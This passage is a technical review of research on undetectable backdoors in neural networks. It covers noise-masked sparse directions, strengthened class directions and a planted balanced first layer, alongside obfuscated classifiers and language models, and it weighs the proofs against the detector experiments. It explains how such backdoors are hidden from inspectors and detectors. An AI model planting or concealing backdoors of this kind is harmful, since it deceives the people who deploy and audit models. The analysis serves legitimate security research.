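Here, too, the key helps less than it seems to, because any longer input raises the average. Someone without the key could stretch the input to length 4, which is also a change of 3, and get an average of 1.60. A larger $\lambda$ would increase the key's advantage, but never beyond a factor of $\sqrt{1+\theta}$. Using the key does, however, change only a few coordinates, whereas stretching changes them all. Goldwasser and colleagues present this network as a sketch and say they made no effort to optimise it.

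Later researchers reused its hiding place, a secret direction in the weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the direction in which data varies most, and sparse PCA looks for such a direction with few non-zero coordinates. In the sparse PCA detection problem, a tester receives $t$ vectors and must decide whether they came from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ or from $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^\top)$ for some unknown sparse $v$.

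Ordinary PCA fails because random samples vary more in some directions than in others, even when the true variance is the same in every direction. With 1,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the measured variances along the principal directions range from about 0 to 4 when every true variance is 1, so a true variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out. A tester who knew $v$ could measure the variance along it and would get about 1.5. A tester with unlimited time could try every set of 31 coordinates, but there are about $10^{59}$ of them.

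The belief that no efficient method exists rests on the presumed hardness of another problem, planted clique. In this problem, someone starts with a random graph, where each pair of nodes is connected with probability one half, then secretly chooses $k$ nodes and connects them all to one another. If $k$ is well below the square root of the number of nodes, no known polynomial-time algorithm can detect the change. Researchers have shown that an efficient test for sparse PCA, in the range the backdoor uses, would also solve planted clique.

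This assumption gives a weaker guarantee than the earlier ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that the tester's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but may not become negligible. The planted clique conjecture implies no more than that, and known algorithms solve sparse PCA faster than exhaustive search. So "undetectable" here means that no efficient test keeps a constant advantage as the network grows.

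### Hiding a direction among trained weights

Both 2022 proofs rely on knowing exactly how clean weights are distributed. A trained network's weights depend on its data and on the course of training, and nobody has a formula for them. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor planted in random weights would survive gradient descent.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, who wrote *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start instead from a finished image classifier of the kind people download from a public repository. They change only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn the network's description of an image into scores for the classes. Each weight vector $w_j$ that they change gets some random noise $\eta_j$, with equal variance in every direction, and a random multiple $\xi_j$ of a secret sparse direction $s$:

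$$\text{clean reference: } w_j+\eta_j,\qquad \text{backdoored: } w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s.$$

The clean reference network has the noise but not the secret direction. Subtracting $w_j$ and rescaling the noise to variance 1 leaves samples from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ for the clean network and from $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta ss^\top)$ for the backdoored one, where $\theta$ is the variance of $\xi_j$ divided by the variance of the noise in each coordinate. Telling these two distributions apart is exactly the sparse PCA problem. The trigger is a small fixed pattern, added to an image, that shifts the network's internal representation along $s$.

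Theorem 6.5 of Choudhary and colleagues assumes that sparse PCA is hard and that the number of changed layers is fixed. If $s$ has $k$ non-zero coordinates out of $d$, and the attacker changes $n$ weight vectors in a layer, the condition on that layer is

$$\theta=o\left(k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}\right),$$

so $\theta$ must become vanishingly small compared with the expression in brackets as the layer grows. Then every efficient tester's advantage tends to zero, even with all the weights. The proof turns a tester into a solver for sparse PCA. Someone with samples of unknown origin adds them to the trained weights and runs the tester on the resulting model.

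This argument holds for one layer whose changed vectors are independent draws. With several layers, the secret direction in each depends on the random multiples in the layer before it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a tester can't recover those directions, but this is weaker than claiming that a tester can't notice the dependence. The ResNet-18 and vision transformer in their experiments avoid this problem because each has only one changed layer, but a second problem affects them too. In the final layer, the target class gets the largest multiple, and the experiments also match the other multiples to the classes according to the trained weights. The vectors are then no longer independent draws, so the proof doesn't apply to them as written.

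### What happened in nine tests

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes), and ran each of the nine combinations of network and dataset ten times. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the network put in the attacker's chosen class.

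| Images | Network | Accuracy before / after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% / 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% / 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% / 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 91.1% / 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% / 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% / 95.5% | 95.5% |
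| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 88.7% / 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% / 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% / 97.6% | 70.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy there by 1.5 to 8.5 points, but their results show a drop of only 0.2 points for the vision transformer. On traffic signs, success varied between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. The changed weights contributed to the attack's success, because the same triggers put at most 29% of images in the target class when the network was unmodified.

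Three detectors were then tested on the backdoored models and the noisy clean references. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small image change that makes the model assign every image to one class. FeatureRE searches the network's internal features for a trigger, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. Choudhary and colleagues define a detector's advantage as the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of clean models it flags. The average advantage across all tests was 0.12, where a perfect detector would score 1.

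In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones, so it was no better than guessing. FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored models and 28 clean ones, but it mostly gave every model of a given kind the same verdict, so its results are weak evidence of how well the backdoor was hidden. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 clean ones. Its advantage reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings, so it may have detected a real difference between backdoored and clean models.

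Fine-tuning the last layers on a few hundred clean images weakened the backdoor much more in some models than in others. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time on the small convolutional network and the vision transformer after 20 passes through the data. On ResNet-18, the success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3% with CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 3.1% with images of house numbers. Accuracy usually recovered after one pass, so a client could easily conclude that the model was repaired while the trigger still worked.

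### The tested backdoors are too strong for the theorem

In the table, the noise alone lowered accuracy by at most about a quarter of a point, while the full backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 7 to 9 points. A defender could often distinguish a backdoored ResNet-18 from one with only the noise by measuring accuracy on ordinary images, which should be impossible if the backdoor is undetectable. The vision transformer lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points, which is much closer to the theorem's guarantee.

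The likely reason is the strength of the planted signal. Theorem 6.5 bounds $\theta$ by an expression that is smaller than $k$ in every tested network, but the $\theta$ used was between 128 and 1,164 times $k$. Choudhary and colleagues reply that this ratio doesn't grow with the size of the layer, which is compatible with a condition about ever larger networks. That is true if the number of changed vectors stays fixed, but $\sqrt{\log d}$ grows so slowly that no layer anyone could build would be large enough to hide a signal this strong.

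In ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, the planted part of each changed vector was on average 17 to 50 times as large, in squared length, as the noise meant to mask it. Someone with the original weights could subtract them from the changed ones and see a single direction dominate the difference. The theorem is supposed to hold even against such a defender, but it applies to much weaker signals, and the experiments don't show whether an attack that weak would still work. The evidence that the working backdoors are hard to detect is that three existing detectors mostly missed them.

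### Directions that training has already made

Eggen and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to add a new direction to a network. A network that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal space leads from one to the other. Researchers can find this direction by fitting a linear classifier to the network's internal responses to the two classes and taking the perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, called a concept activation vector. Eggen and colleagues keep only the vector's largest coordinates and strengthen the final weights along the resulting direction. A trigger then pushes a picture of a ship along this direction until the network classifies it as a truck.

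They tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue). Across 16 pairs of classes, the trigger moved between 85% and 100% of images from the source class to the target class. Overall accuracy fell by up to 9 points for ResNet-18 and up to 3 for the vision transformer.

The same triggers had success rates from 0% to 96% on the unmodified networks, and fooled them more than half the time in 9 of the 16 pairs. Changing the weights raised the rate at which the vision transformer misclassified cars as trucks only from 91% to 95%. For one pair of blood cell types, it raised the success rate from 0% to 89%.

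These figures support the claim that trained networks already contain usable directions, at least between some classes. They also make the backdoor less impressive, because in many cases an ordinary adversarial example, which needs no tampering, produces most of the effect. Eggen and colleagues optimised the triggers for the modified networks, so an attacker who optimised them for the clean networks might do even better. They say that all trained networks contain such directions, which is a reasonable inference from how classifiers work, but they tested only two architectures, both on images.

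The backdoors were fairly robust. Neural Cleanse identified none of the 16. Eggen and colleagues also tried removing some weights, capping large ones and adding noise, stopping before accuracy fell by more than 5 points. Most attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time, though capping cut one attack's success rate to 35% and removing weights cut another's to 44%.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for some strengths of the planted signal, no practical test can distinguish this backdoor from the effects of ordinary training. Sparse PCA is hard because the tester doesn't know the secret direction. Here, a defender can estimate the direction by fitting the same kind of linear classifier, but has no baseline for the variance along it. Training itself produces directions with unusually high variance, so high variance along the ship-to-truck direction could come from a backdoor or from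 the network learning to tell ships from trucks. The researchers can't say which signal strengths make the backdoor undetectable, and they assume that the defender can't train clean models for comparison, a few dozen of which would provide a baseline.

### Which clean model should count

Eggen and colleagues object that Choudhary and colleagues' theorem uses the wrong clean models for comparison. Those models are trained networks with noise added to their last layers, and honest makers don't ship such networks. Eggen and colleagues write that the result is "no longer a naturally occurring model weight distribution".

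Choudhary and colleagues chose it because a downloaded model is a single set of weights, with no known distribution of clean alternatives to compare it with, and the noise creates one. They then argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it behaves. If the noise is small enough not to change the network's answers, the noisy model is as clean as the original, and a sound detector must classify it as clean. A detector that can't distinguish the noisy model from the backdoored one must then classify the backdoored one as clean too. The argument doesn't depend on anyone producing the noisy model in practice.

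In the experiments, the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of test images. Choudhary and colleagues' proof of agreement covers only inputs for which the original network scores one class clearly above the others, though they sometimes say the two networks compute the same function on every input.

Their argument limits any detector that must never reject a harmless model. But a platform that hosts models could use a looser rule, such as rejecting every classifier whose last layer seems to contain added noise. This would reject only a few harmless models, because honest makers have little reason to add noise. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and the experiments don't test it, because the detectors never compared backdoored models with the originals. Choudhary and colleagues say the results carry over because the two clean versions give almost the same answers. That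 would be right for a detector that looks only at answers, but one that reads the weights could notice the noise.

Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother ones. This objection matters less, because the argument for undetectability concerns only how the weights are distributed. Choudhary and colleagues use ReLU to show that the trigger's signal passes from one layer to the next and that the noise does little harm.

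The objection about noise is the serious one, but Eggen and colleagues can't offer a theorem. They want to compare backdoored networks with naturally trained ones, and a proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that training produces. They call finding that description an open problem.

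## A secret planted in a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the need for such a description by hiding their secret in the network's first layer, a random matrix that training never changes. An honest trainer draws this matrix from a known distribution, while a dishonest one draws it from a slightly different distribution and does everything else honestly. The two distributions are statistically close, whereas the earlier white-box undetectable backdoors are hidden only from efficient tests.

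### Different inputs, nearly the same output

This backdoor gives its owner the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, which researchers call invariance-based adversarial examples. The owner changes an input in a way that should move the output a long way, and the output hardly moves. Two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ are a $\delta$-colliding pair for a model $M$ if

$$\|M(x')-M(x)\|\le\delta.$$

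The key is a single vector $z$, and Activate turns any input $x$ into a colliding partner $x+z$.

Collisions matter most for embedding models, which should give similar lists of numbers only to similar items. If a platform compares embeddings to find copies of banned pictures, a collision could make it flag a picture that isn't a copy.

### Conditions on the network

The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

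1. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by a frozen matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Its entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $m$ is much smaller than $n$, so the layer compresses the input.
2. The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances very much. Apart from that, training can change them freely.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like pixel values from 0 to 255.

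Engineers use random matrices of this kind to shorten data because they roughly preserve the distances between points, as Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. But this guarantee holds only for points chosen without looking at the matrix. Since $A$ has more columns than rows, anyone who sees it can find a non-zero vector that it maps exactly to zero.

The third condition blocks this attack. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the inputs must be both limited in size and whole numbers. If only their size is limited, an attacker can scale the vector down until it fits. If they only have to be whole numbers, the attacker can scale it up until rounding makes no difference. With both restrictions, the attacker has to look for a small whole-number vector that $A$ sends close to zero.

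The security proof needs the second condition. If later layers could shrink distances without limit, outsiders might find collisions there without having to attack $A$. The condition excludes ordinary ReLU units, because they erase all differences between negative numbers. The network uses leaky ReLU units instead, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01.

### Choosing the secret first

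The dishonest trainer starts by picking $z$ at random, with every coordinate either $+1$ or $-1$. For each row of the matrix, the trainer then draws an ordinary normal vector $g_i$ and a tiny number $b_i$, at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in size, and sets

$$a_i = g_i+\frac{b_i-\langle g_i,z\rangle}{n}\,z.$$

This makes $\langle a_i,z\rangle$ exactly $b_i$, so every coordinate of $Az$ is tiny. The correction changes each weight by only about $1/\sqrt n$. Adding $z$ to an input barely changes the first layer's output, because $A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$. The later layers can't magnify the difference much.

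In Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU network, the weights vary slightly too much along the secret direction. Here they hardly vary along it at all.

Finding $z$ from $A$ is a balancing problem. Each row of $A$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and the plus and minus signs in $z$ divide it into two groups with almost equal sums. The same division has to balance all $m$ lists. For 100 lists of 10,000 numbers, divisions exist with $\kappa$ around $2^{-n/m}=2^{-100}$, but the best known efficient algorithm, by Bansal and Spencer, only reaches about $\sqrt{m/n}=0.1$.

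Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, prove that efficient algorithms can't do much better when the matrix has far more columns than rows, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. They show how to use any better algorithm to find short vectors in an arbitrary lattice. Random Gaussian points look uniform when wrapped around the cells of any lattice, so they can serve as the columns of $A$. If the algorithm finds signs that make the columns nearly cancel, the same signs yield a lattice vector shorter than the starting ones. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) extend this hardness result from plus and minus signs to all small whole numbers.

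### Why the matrix still looks random

Choosing $z$ first makes some matrices more likely than they should be. Suppose a row has two entries, and a choice of signs counts as a solution if the signed sum is at most 0.1 in absolute value. The row (1.00, 1.05) has two solutions, $(+1,-1)$ and $(-1,+1)$. The row (0.02, 0.03) has four, and (1.00, 0.20) has none. An honest trainer might draw any of these rows, but a dishonest trainer could never draw the last one. The dishonest trainer would also over-represent the row with four solutions by a factor of two relative to the row with two, because twice as many choices of $z$ lead to it.

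In general, write $N(A)$ for the number of sign vectors that $A$ sends close enough to zero. If $\rho_0$ is the honest density and $\rho_1$ the dishonest one, then

$$\rho_1(A)=\rho_0(A)\cdot\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]}.$$

Planted and honest matrices would have the same distribution if every matrix had the same number of solutions. In large matrices the number is enormous and varies relatively little. With $n=10{,}000$, $m=100$ and $\kappa=2\cdot2^{-n/m}$, an honest matrix has about $2\times10^{20}$ solutions on average. A tester with unlimited time could find one, but this wouldn't show that the matrix was planted, because honest matrices have solutions too. Bogdanov and colleagues remark that natural networks can therefore contain cryptographic hardness that nobody put there.

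To measure the variation, they compare $\mathbb E[N^2]$ with $\mathbb E[N]^2$. The first counts pairs of sign vectors that are both solutions. If the cosine of the angle between two vectors is $\rho$, knowing that one is a solution raises the other's chance by a factor of at most $(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}$. Two random sign vectors are almost at right angles, with $\rho$ typically around $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 here, and the factor is then only 1.005. Nearly identical vectors have a much larger factor, but such pairs are extremely rare. Adding up all the pairs gives

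$$\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}\le 1+O\!\left(\frac mn\log\frac nm+e^{-\Omega(m)}\right).$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence, or about $\sqrt{m/n}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

### Theorem 7

For this backdoor, strength is the smallest output distance that any efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest distance the owner ever gets with $z$. Theorem 7 of Bogdanov and colleagues states that every efficient training procedure meeting the three conditions has a backdoored version with

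$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac mn}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \text{strength}=\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta}\right).$$

The tildes hide small factors, and $\beta$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the later layers stretch distances. The bound on strength relies on the assumption that the lattice problems are hard, but the bound on distance needs no assumption.

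For $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, ignoring constants and taking $\beta=1$, the distance is $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$ and the strength is

$$\frac{2^{100}}{\sqrt{10^6}}\approx\frac{1.27\times10^{30}}{1000}\approx1.3\times10^{27}.$$

An ordinary sign vector moves the first layer's output by about 1,000. The secret one moves it by about $10^{-27}$, and the theorem says that no outsider can get much below 1. (When they state the two distances separately, Bogdanov and colleagues leave a factor of $\sqrt n$ out of each, but the omissions cancel in the strength.)

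The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Leaky ReLU units with the usual constant of 0.01 can multiply $\beta$ by 100 in every layer. Ten layers would lower the guaranteed strength to about $10^7$, and fourteen would eliminate the guarantee.

The strength also requires extremely precise weights. The proof allows as many digits as necessary, but rounding the weights to standard 32-bit numbers would alone move the output by about $10^{-5}$, unless the trainer chose the rounding carefully. The owner would still have a large advantage over outsiders, but far less than $10^{27}$.

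The proof that outsiders can't find collisions begins by assuming that an outsider has found one, a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. Since the later layers don't shrink distances much, $Ax$ and $Ax'$ must nearly coincide, so $x'-x$ is a small whole-number vector that $A$ sends close to zero. Finding such a vector is hard when $A$ is truly random. But a total variation distance of 0.1 between backdoored and truly random matrices doesn't rule out an attack that works on a tenth of the backdoored matrices and on none of the random ones. The proof therefore uses the Rényi divergence, which guarantees that an attack with success probability $p$ on backdoored matrices succeeds on truly random ones with probability at least about $p^2$.

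### The advantage that remains

Because a backdoored matrix has almost no component along $z$, its squared weights add up to slightly less, on average, than those of an honest matrix. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for honest matrices and 999,900 for backdoored ones, and both have a standard deviation of about 1,400. A tester who reports a backdoor whenever the total is below 999,950 has an advantage of about 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this test is the best possible up to constant and logarithmic factors. With $\kappa=2\cdot2^{-n/m}$, their proof limits the advantage of any test to about 0.13.

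An advantage of 0.03 barely helps a client with one model, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as fast as $\sqrt{m/n}$. In this respect the guarantee is weaker than the one for the 2022 cosine network, where an efficient tester's advantage is negligible. A tester could also combine evidence from many models. Adding up the totals for about 800 first layers from the same trainer, each with its own secret, would give the right verdict about 84% of the time.

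Statistical undetectability doesn't depend on what anyone can compute. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would expose the backdoor in the cosine network. In this network, the same algorithm might help outsiders find their own collisions, which would make the key less valuable, but the backdoor would stay just as hard to detect. The lattices here are unstructured, and according to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use such lattices.

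### Boots and balancing algorithms

As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. A frozen first layer reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. They chose an embedding model because a classifier's ten outputs would require another compressing layer, which would break the second condition.

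A linear classifier on the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models on the raw pictures. So a network can meet the conditions and still learn something useful. To make the trigger's effect visible, the researchers added a scaled-up copy of $z$ and made all the pictures greyer to keep every pixel in range. This lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot's embedding was much closer to that of its backdoored version than to that of another ankle boot.

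The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but it is far outside the range where the theorem is useful. With $n=784$ and $m=256$, and ignoring constants, the formulas give a total variation distance of 0.57 and a strength of 0.02. At any strength below 1, the key has no guaranteed value. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan also leave open whether balancing is hard when the number of columns is only a fixed multiple of the number of rows. The backdoored boot is also less alarming than the word "collision" suggests, because it is a picture of the same boot with a noise pattern on top, and a client might well want a network to ignore such noise.

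A second set of experiments tested how well someone without the key could do compared with someone who has it. The researchers planted a vector in matrices with 100 columns and ran three algorithms on them. The first picks the column with the smallest norm. The second goes through the columns one at a time, keeping the running total small. The third finds a vector that the matrix sends to zero and rounds it. The table gives the size of the resulting output, where smaller is better, and shows the best of 100 runs for the second and third algorithms.

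| Rows | Planted vector | Smallest column | One column at a time | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector beat the best algorithm by a factor of about 190 million to 390 million. However, these backdoors are too strong to be statistically undetectable. With 10 rows, the chance that an honest matrix has even one sign vector this good is below $10^{-70}$, so a tester with unlimited computing power who found one would know that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that efficient tests may still fail to detect the backdoors.

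Their evidence for that suggestion is limited. Every row of one backdoored matrix passed a standard test for normally distributed numbers, with p-values above 0.1. But the planted vector in these experiments consisted entirely of plus ones, so the weights in each row added up to almost exactly zero. A test of the distribution's shape can't notice that, though simple addition would. (A random $z$ would prevent this shortcut.)

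The LLL algorithm, the classic method for finding short vectors in lattices, is a more serious threat because it is certain to find the planted vector if $\kappa$ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 columns and three-tenths as many rows, it failed as long as $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. The researchers expect rounding errors to defeat it in larger matrices. But LLL can also run in exact arithmetic, so the matrices in the table may be less secure than the results for the other three algorithms suggest.

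### Proving who trained a model

The owner can also use $z$ openly to prove that they trained the model. A verifier runs the model on the all-zero input and on $z$, and accepts if the two outputs are close enough. This takes only two queries and no access to the weights. The trainer always passes, and anyone else who passes with the same model must have solved the balancing problem.

Revealing $z$ proves ownership only once, since anyone who has seen it can present it again. The backdoor is also as easy to replicate as the one in the cosine network, since every triggered input uses the same vector. For ownership, Bogdanov and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the owner show that they know a suitable vector without revealing it. They expect this to be practical because the check is simple, but they haven't built it.

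The guarantee covers only an exact copy of the model. A thief can pick a new sign vector and apply the trainer's correction to the stolen matrix. In the example with 10,000 columns, this changes each weight by about 0.01 and gives the thief a valid proof of their own. It also raises the distance for the original $z$ from about $10^{-27}$ to about 10, which is too large for a verifier to accept safely. A buyer who fears a hidden $z$ could remove nearly all of the owner's advantage by adding noise of about 0.01 to every weight in the first layer, without needing to know whether there was a backdoor.

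### How far this is from a language model

A language model meets one of the three conditions because its tokens are discrete. But Theorem 7 requires a frozen first layer, and a language model's first layer is a table of token embeddings, which training adjusts along with everything else. Even slight updates to the weights would break the cancellation the backdoor depends on.

Adding $z$ to a prompt doesn't make sense either, because changing every entry of a one-hot encoding by plus or minus one produces something that isn't a token. The later layers don't meet the conditions. They compress a whole window of text into one distribution over the next token, and many different prompts should lead to nearly the same distribution, so outsiders can find collisions by rephrasing a question.

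## What each proof assumes and what it compares

Theorem 7 requires a frozen first layer, so it does not apply to language models. Every construction also depends on what the defender is allowed to inspect, which problem the proof assumes is hard, and which clean models it uses for comparison. In the table, "weights" means white-box access and "iO" means indistinguishability obfuscation.

| Construction | Kind of model | What the defender has | Property proved | Hardness assumption | Honest reference | Built and tested? |
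|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Queries | Undetectable, non-replicable; unelicitable even with the weights | One-way functions | The classifier without the check, however trained | Yes, on images, by Ngo and colleagues |
| Cosine network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One layer of random features | Weights, training data, random numbers | Undetectable | Lattice problems | Normally distributed features | No |
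| Random ReLU network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One random hidden layer | Weights, training data, random numbers | Undetectable, with an advantage that tends to zero | Sparse PCA | Normally distributed weights | No |
| Obfuscated classifier (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any neural classifier, rebuilt from a circuit | Weights | Undetectable, non-replicable | One-way functions, iO | Obfuscated clean network, padded to equal size | No |
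| Obfuscated language model (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any language model, rebuilt from a circuit | Weights | Undetectable | One-way functions, iO, a steganographic function | Obfuscated clean model, padded to equal size | No |
| One altered answer (Christiano and colleagues) | Boolean circuits | The circuit and one suspect input | Trigger unrecognisable, hence also undetectable and unelicitable | One-way functions, iO | Obfuscated pseudorandom function | No |
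| Direction masked by noise (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*) | Trained image classifiers | Weights, data distribution | Undetectable, with an advantage that tends to zero | Sparse PCA | Trained weights plus noise | Yes, with signals too strong for the theorem |
| Strengthened class direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Trained image classifiers | Weights, but no clean models | None (undetectability conjectured) | None stated | Ordinarily trained networks | Yes |
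| Balanced first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a frozen first layer | Weights, unlimited computing time | Statistically undetectable; efficient outsiders find no comparable collisions | None for undetectability, lattice problems for collisions | Gaussian first layer | Yes, at a size where the theorem guarantees little |

The four "yes" entries in the last column are less impressive than they look. Ngo and colleagues kept black-box undetectability but lost non-replicability, because their signature doesn't cover the whole image. None of these works reports testing a network to which a white-box proof applies at a useful strength.

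The defender's data can matter as much as the assumption. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a 2021 construction by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon that also combines iO with signatures. It yields a model that fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, yet looks the same as one that generalises well. A bank would catch this model at once by testing it on a few hundred past loans that the trainer never saw, so the result can hold only against an inspector without such data. The same test would miss the backdoors in the table because triggered inputs are so rare.

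### Clean models that hardly anyone makes

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability relative to a training algorithm, and have in mind one the client specifies. A client who orders a network with random cosine features should get normally distributed features, so a backdoored network should be compared with networks that have such features. The definition is harder to apply when a bank orders a good loan model and leaves the method to the supplier.

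A white-box proof also needs the honest algorithm to make random choices. If training were deterministic, an inspector with the same data could repeat it and compare the weights, and any difference would expose the tampering. In each white-box proof, the attacker therefore hides the secret among random choices with a known distribution, such as random features, the obfuscator's coin tosses, added noise or a Gaussian matrix.

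Training a transformer is also random, but nobody can describe the distribution of the finished weights, and no white-box proof in the table uses that distribution as the honest reference. Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored networks with ordinarily trained ones, including vision transformers, but they offer a conjecture, not a proof. The signature check works with any training procedure, so it covers an ordinary transformer classifier, but only against a defender limited to querying the model.

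The choice of reference matters most for the obfuscated models. Suppose one supplier in a thousand is malicious, and every malicious supplier obfuscates. If half of the honest suppliers also obfuscate, an obfuscated model has a backdoor with probability 0.2%. If only 1% of honest suppliers do, the probability is 9%, and if none do, it is 100%. Theorem 4.2 of Kalavasis and colleagues holds in all three cases because it compares obfuscated models only with one another.

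More generally, let $p$ be the share of honest suppliers who obfuscate. A bank that rejects every obfuscated model has an advantage of

$$\Pr[\text{reject}\mid\text{backdoored}]-\Pr[\text{reject}\mid\text{clean}] = 1-p,$$

and the theorem implies that no efficient test does noticeably better. The advantage disappears only when $p=1$, which is the case the theorem describes. At present $p$ is zero, since nobody can run iO on a useful network, so a look at the architecture would be a perfect test for this backdoor.

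The honest models of Bogdanov and colleagues are easier to defend, because a client might well order a network that starts with a random compressing matrix. But a frozen Gaussian first layer would stand out in a model sold as an ordinary transformer. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the result extends beyond Gaussian matrices, but leave the question open.

### Reasons to obfuscate an honest model

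Kalavasis and colleagues reply that firms have good reasons to obfuscate their networks. Obfuscation would hide trade secrets and stop competitors from reusing parts of a network as a starting point for their own. It would also make some attacks harder, because an attacker who can read the weights can use gradient descent to search for weaknesses.

The trade-secret argument is weaker than it looks, because firms already have an easier way to keep a model secret. They can run it on their own servers and answer queries. Kalavasis and colleagues note that developers of large language models often do this. Customers of such a service have only black-box access, so the plain signature check is already undetectable to them without obfuscation. A firm that publishes its weights has decided it doesn't need the secrecy.

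That leaves suppliers who must hand over the weights but don't want anyone to read them. A bank that can't send customer records to an outside server would need such a supplier. But those suppliers would need an obfuscator that runs in reasonable time.

Privacy is another reason for them, though a partial one. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that obfuscation doesn't stop attacks that need only the model's answers, such as working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Those attacks require other defences, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model.

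Another reply holds regardless of what firms do. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* argues that a sound detector must accept every harmless model, and this applies to obfuscated models too. A detector that accepts all clean obfuscated networks will also accept backdoored ones, because it can't tell the two apart. The game of Christiano and colleagues has the same requirement, since the attacker chooses the original function.

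Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. Their black-box theorem supports this for clients who can only query the model. For clients who have the weights, the conclusion is broader than their proofs support, because the white-box proofs cover only two kinds of shallow network. A buyer can also turn down a model even if it is harmless, and could insist on a standard transformer with readable weights.

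### Hidden, untriggerable and uncopyable

Only the obfuscated classifier is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could have both properties in a natural training procedure. Kalavasis and colleagues have answered that question only if obfuscation counts as natural. They think it unlikely that anyone can plant white-box undetectable backdoors in arbitrary training procedures, so they restrict the procedure.

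A defender with the weights can see the signature check but can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor (it is unelicitable), or make new triggers from ones already seen (it is non-replicable). A password protected by a one-way function is also visible and unelicitable, but anyone who sees an input containing the password can reuse it.

Undetectability often implies unelicitability, because a search that finds a trigger can serve as a test for the backdoor. The obfuscated language model illustrates this. Suppose some efficient search found triggered prompts with probability $\alpha$. Someone with a string $r$ of unknown origin could build the backdoored circuit around $r$, obfuscate it, run the search, and check whether the prompt it returns satisfies

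$$\mathrm{PRG}(\sigma^{-1}(t)) = r.$$

If $r$ came from the pseudorandom generator, this would happen with probability $\alpha$. If $r$ were truly random, it would almost never happen, because almost certainly no seed produces $r$. A secure generator rules out such a test, so $\alpha$ must be negligible. Kalavasis and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their construction, and it would hold even if the searcher could read the circuit before obfuscation. (It concerns only the hidden second model. A user might still talk the honest model into similar behaviour.)

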